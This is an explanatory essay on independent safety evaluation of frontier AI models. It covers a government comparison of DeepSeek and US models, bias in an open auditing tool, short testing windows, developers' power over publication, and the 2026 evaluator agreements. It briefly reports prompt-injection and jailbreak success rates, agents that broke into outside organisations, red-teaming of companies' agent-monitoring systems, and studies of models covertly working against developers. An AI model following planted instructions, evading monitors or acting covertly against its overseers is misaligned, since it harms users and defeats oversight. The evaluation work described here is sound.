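CAISI's September 2025 comparison of DeepSeek and US models found much larger gaps. CAISI ran 19 benchmarks, and some of the most striking results concerned security. In a prompt injection test, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as those running on the leading US models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

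Small samples are unlikely to explain differences of this size, but how the models were run might explain part of them. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them without a company's filters. A US model tested through an API may have protections around it as well as those it learned in training. The comparison is fair for a business choosing between the two as it would use them, but it is a poorer guide to which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably. An American open-weight model is a closer match for that purpose.

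CAISI measured censorship by counting how often models repeated narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. That count is relevant to a US agency, but without an equivalent test of American political narratives, it can't show which models are more neutral overall.

### Petri and other open tests

A developer or research group can also publish a test so that anyone can run it on any model. Anthropic did this in October 2025 with Petri, its automated auditing tool. The company ran Petri on 14 models from several developers, starting from 111 short instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall results, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.

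A narrow win for Anthropic's model in Anthropic's own test deserves some suspicion. If a Claude model is the judge, it may give higher scores to answers that sound like its own, or apply Anthropic's standards of good behaviour. Suppose two models misbehave equally often, but the judge fails to count a tenth of one model's faults because of how that model explains them. That model will score better, and running more scenarios will only make its false lead look more certain.

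Because the software is open, outsiders can check for this cheaply by keeping the transcripts and having a judge from another developer score them again. If the order of the models changes, the original ranking depended on the judge. They should then replace the auditor too, because an auditor that can predict Claude's habits may be better at provoking Claude, which would put Anthropic's model at a disadvantage. Replacing the auditor costs more because it requires running new conversations.

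Anthropic had another advantage that a different judge wouldn't remove. It had used early versions of Petri on its own models before release, so it had a chance to fix faults that the tool is good at finding. Other developers could do the same once the tool was public, so an outside group that wants to compare developers should write new instructions and keep them private until it has finished.

### How much time testers get

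What outside testers find can depend on the conditions they work under. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), UK AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025. Anthropic released the model a week later.

Testing windows could be even shorter in 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days, got four, and reduced the scope of its work to fit. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

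Unequal testing time can make the less cooperative developer look safer. Suppose two developers' models share a flaw that testers have a 5% chance of finding on each working day. Testers have about a 19% chance of finding it in four days and about a 64% chance in 20, so the developer that allows only four days will probably receive the more favorable report.

Testers also vary their methods from one developer to the next. In November 2025 OpenAI described its external testing as open-ended, with each group applying its own methods to a particular capability. This is a good way to find surprises, but it doesn't produce results that can be compared across companies.

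### Who can block a finding

Outsiders may also need a developer's approval to publish. The Future of Life Institute found that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could publish independently, but only after Anthropic had reviewed and possibly redacted the text. Anthropic also published its own summary of the evaluators' main findings.

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve METR's post. Both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

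An outside reviewer can still disagree with a developer under such arrangements. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read both redacted and unredacted drafts, so they could see what Anthropic was withholding from the public. In May 2026, METR published its view that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its argument about the risks of automated AI research (METR, 2026). It then issued an updated review, anticipating changes to Anthropic's report.

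On 20 October 2026 METR published another review, this time of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings in Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, in the newsletter thezvi, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. A reviewer can reject an argument and still accept its conclusion on other evidence. A single pass-or-fail verdict would have hidden the disagreement about method.

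Redactions can remove the evidence readers most need. METR also investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in 2026. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR acknowledged that some of the findings with the most influence on its conclusions about risk were redacted. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers can see METR's conclusion that nothing was about to slow the acceleration, but they can't check the analysis behind it.

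### Money and relationships

Nobody pays METR for its evaluations, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it model access and free tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. METR has acknowledged that this support and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. It raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in the six months to August 2026, which can pay for staff and computing, but it still depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

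Commercial firms can have more direct conflicts of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, which also works with Anthropic to promote its products to companies. NPR found that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict. A month later, Anthropic listed economic and operational independence among its four conditions for evaluators of frontier models. According to Punto Informatico, an evaluator would break that condition by, for example, owning shares in the developer or receiving funding from it. Accenture does not seem to fully meet the condition, even if a separate part of the firm does the testing.

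Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. It also proposes that auditors disclose financial ties and that people who move between developers and auditors observe a cooling-off period.

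In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper places the best existing practice at the lowest level and recommends the next level up as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Several of its listed authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits, although these authors also know the current problems first-hand.

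### The autumn 2026 agreements

After a summer in which AI agents broke into outside organisations, developers offered evaluators more access. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord, agreeing among other things to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord doesn't prescribe a common test.

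Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the two companies had at first sought significant power over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible during the talks, according to one of Reuters' sources. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, allow prompt publication, and disclose any redactions or limits on access.

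Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the terms. Anthropic's employees can share information with the METR team much as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike METR, which Anthropic chose, those examiners answer to a government.

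Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access. METR is the only evaluator at the highest level and can publish without Anthropic's approval. Evaluators at the middle level can too, but they get less information. SecureBio is reviewing Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment at the lowest level, where evaluators need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the work supports its commitments under the White House accord. The table compares the scope and access of the agreements at both companies.

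| Agreement | What the evaluator examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with office space, company computers and internal systems; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
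| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, tests, results and safety documents |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training, to find and fix faults | Researchers working inside OpenAI with Goodfire's own software |

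*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. A second assessment, on OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

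Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo's team can speak to, and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, said he had watched outside evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access after Altman had promised much more. The three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Their criticism is worth taking seriously because they had inside knowledge, but they were also in a dispute with OpenAI.

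The rules on publication vary too. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

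Goodfire's work is the least like an audit because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Goodfire looks more independent in one respect. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down.

### Deeper access can make comparison harder

Evaluators who work inside a company can resolve doubts that make its published scores hard to interpret. They can find out which checkpoint was tested, whether similar tasks were in the training data, and how many versions the company tried before choosing one. They can also look for misbehaviour in records of real use instead of relying only on invented scenarios. These checks make each developer's results more trustworthy.

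In the short run, though, the agreements probably make results from different developers less comparable. METR can examine risks across much of Anthropic but only one training run at OpenAI. If it finds more problems at Anthropic, the most likely reason may be that it could look in more places. METR also used unreleased models to estimate how fast Anthropic's capabilities were advancing, and the first phase of its work at OpenAI would not produce a comparable estimate.

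Two smaller METR projects are easier to compare, since both lasted three weeks and had the same general aim. In early 2026, a METR employee attacked part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, had done the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. But the number of vulnerabilities wouldn't show which company's monitoring is better, because OpenAI faced an extra attacker, the testers may have covered different shares of each company's system, and the second team could learn from the first.

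Evaluators may also avoid comparisons to keep their access. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot risk assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. According to a reader's comment beneath the report, METR admits in a footnote that companies could leave the project silently, and that it held back some unflattering claims to protect its working relationships. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer disclosure standards for future assessments. If a company can withdraw without anyone knowing, an embarrassing comparison could lead it to leave.

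Developers and evaluators could add a small common test to every agreement without giving up the benefits of deep access. Each company would provide its strongest internal model on the same date and allow the same number of testing days. The evaluator would run the same tasks on each model, both in a shared harness and in the company's own. The agreements would also need identical redaction rules, because otherwise one company could hide a weak result that another had to publish. The evaluator could spend the rest of its time on whatever looked most worrying at each company, and report those findings without ranking them.
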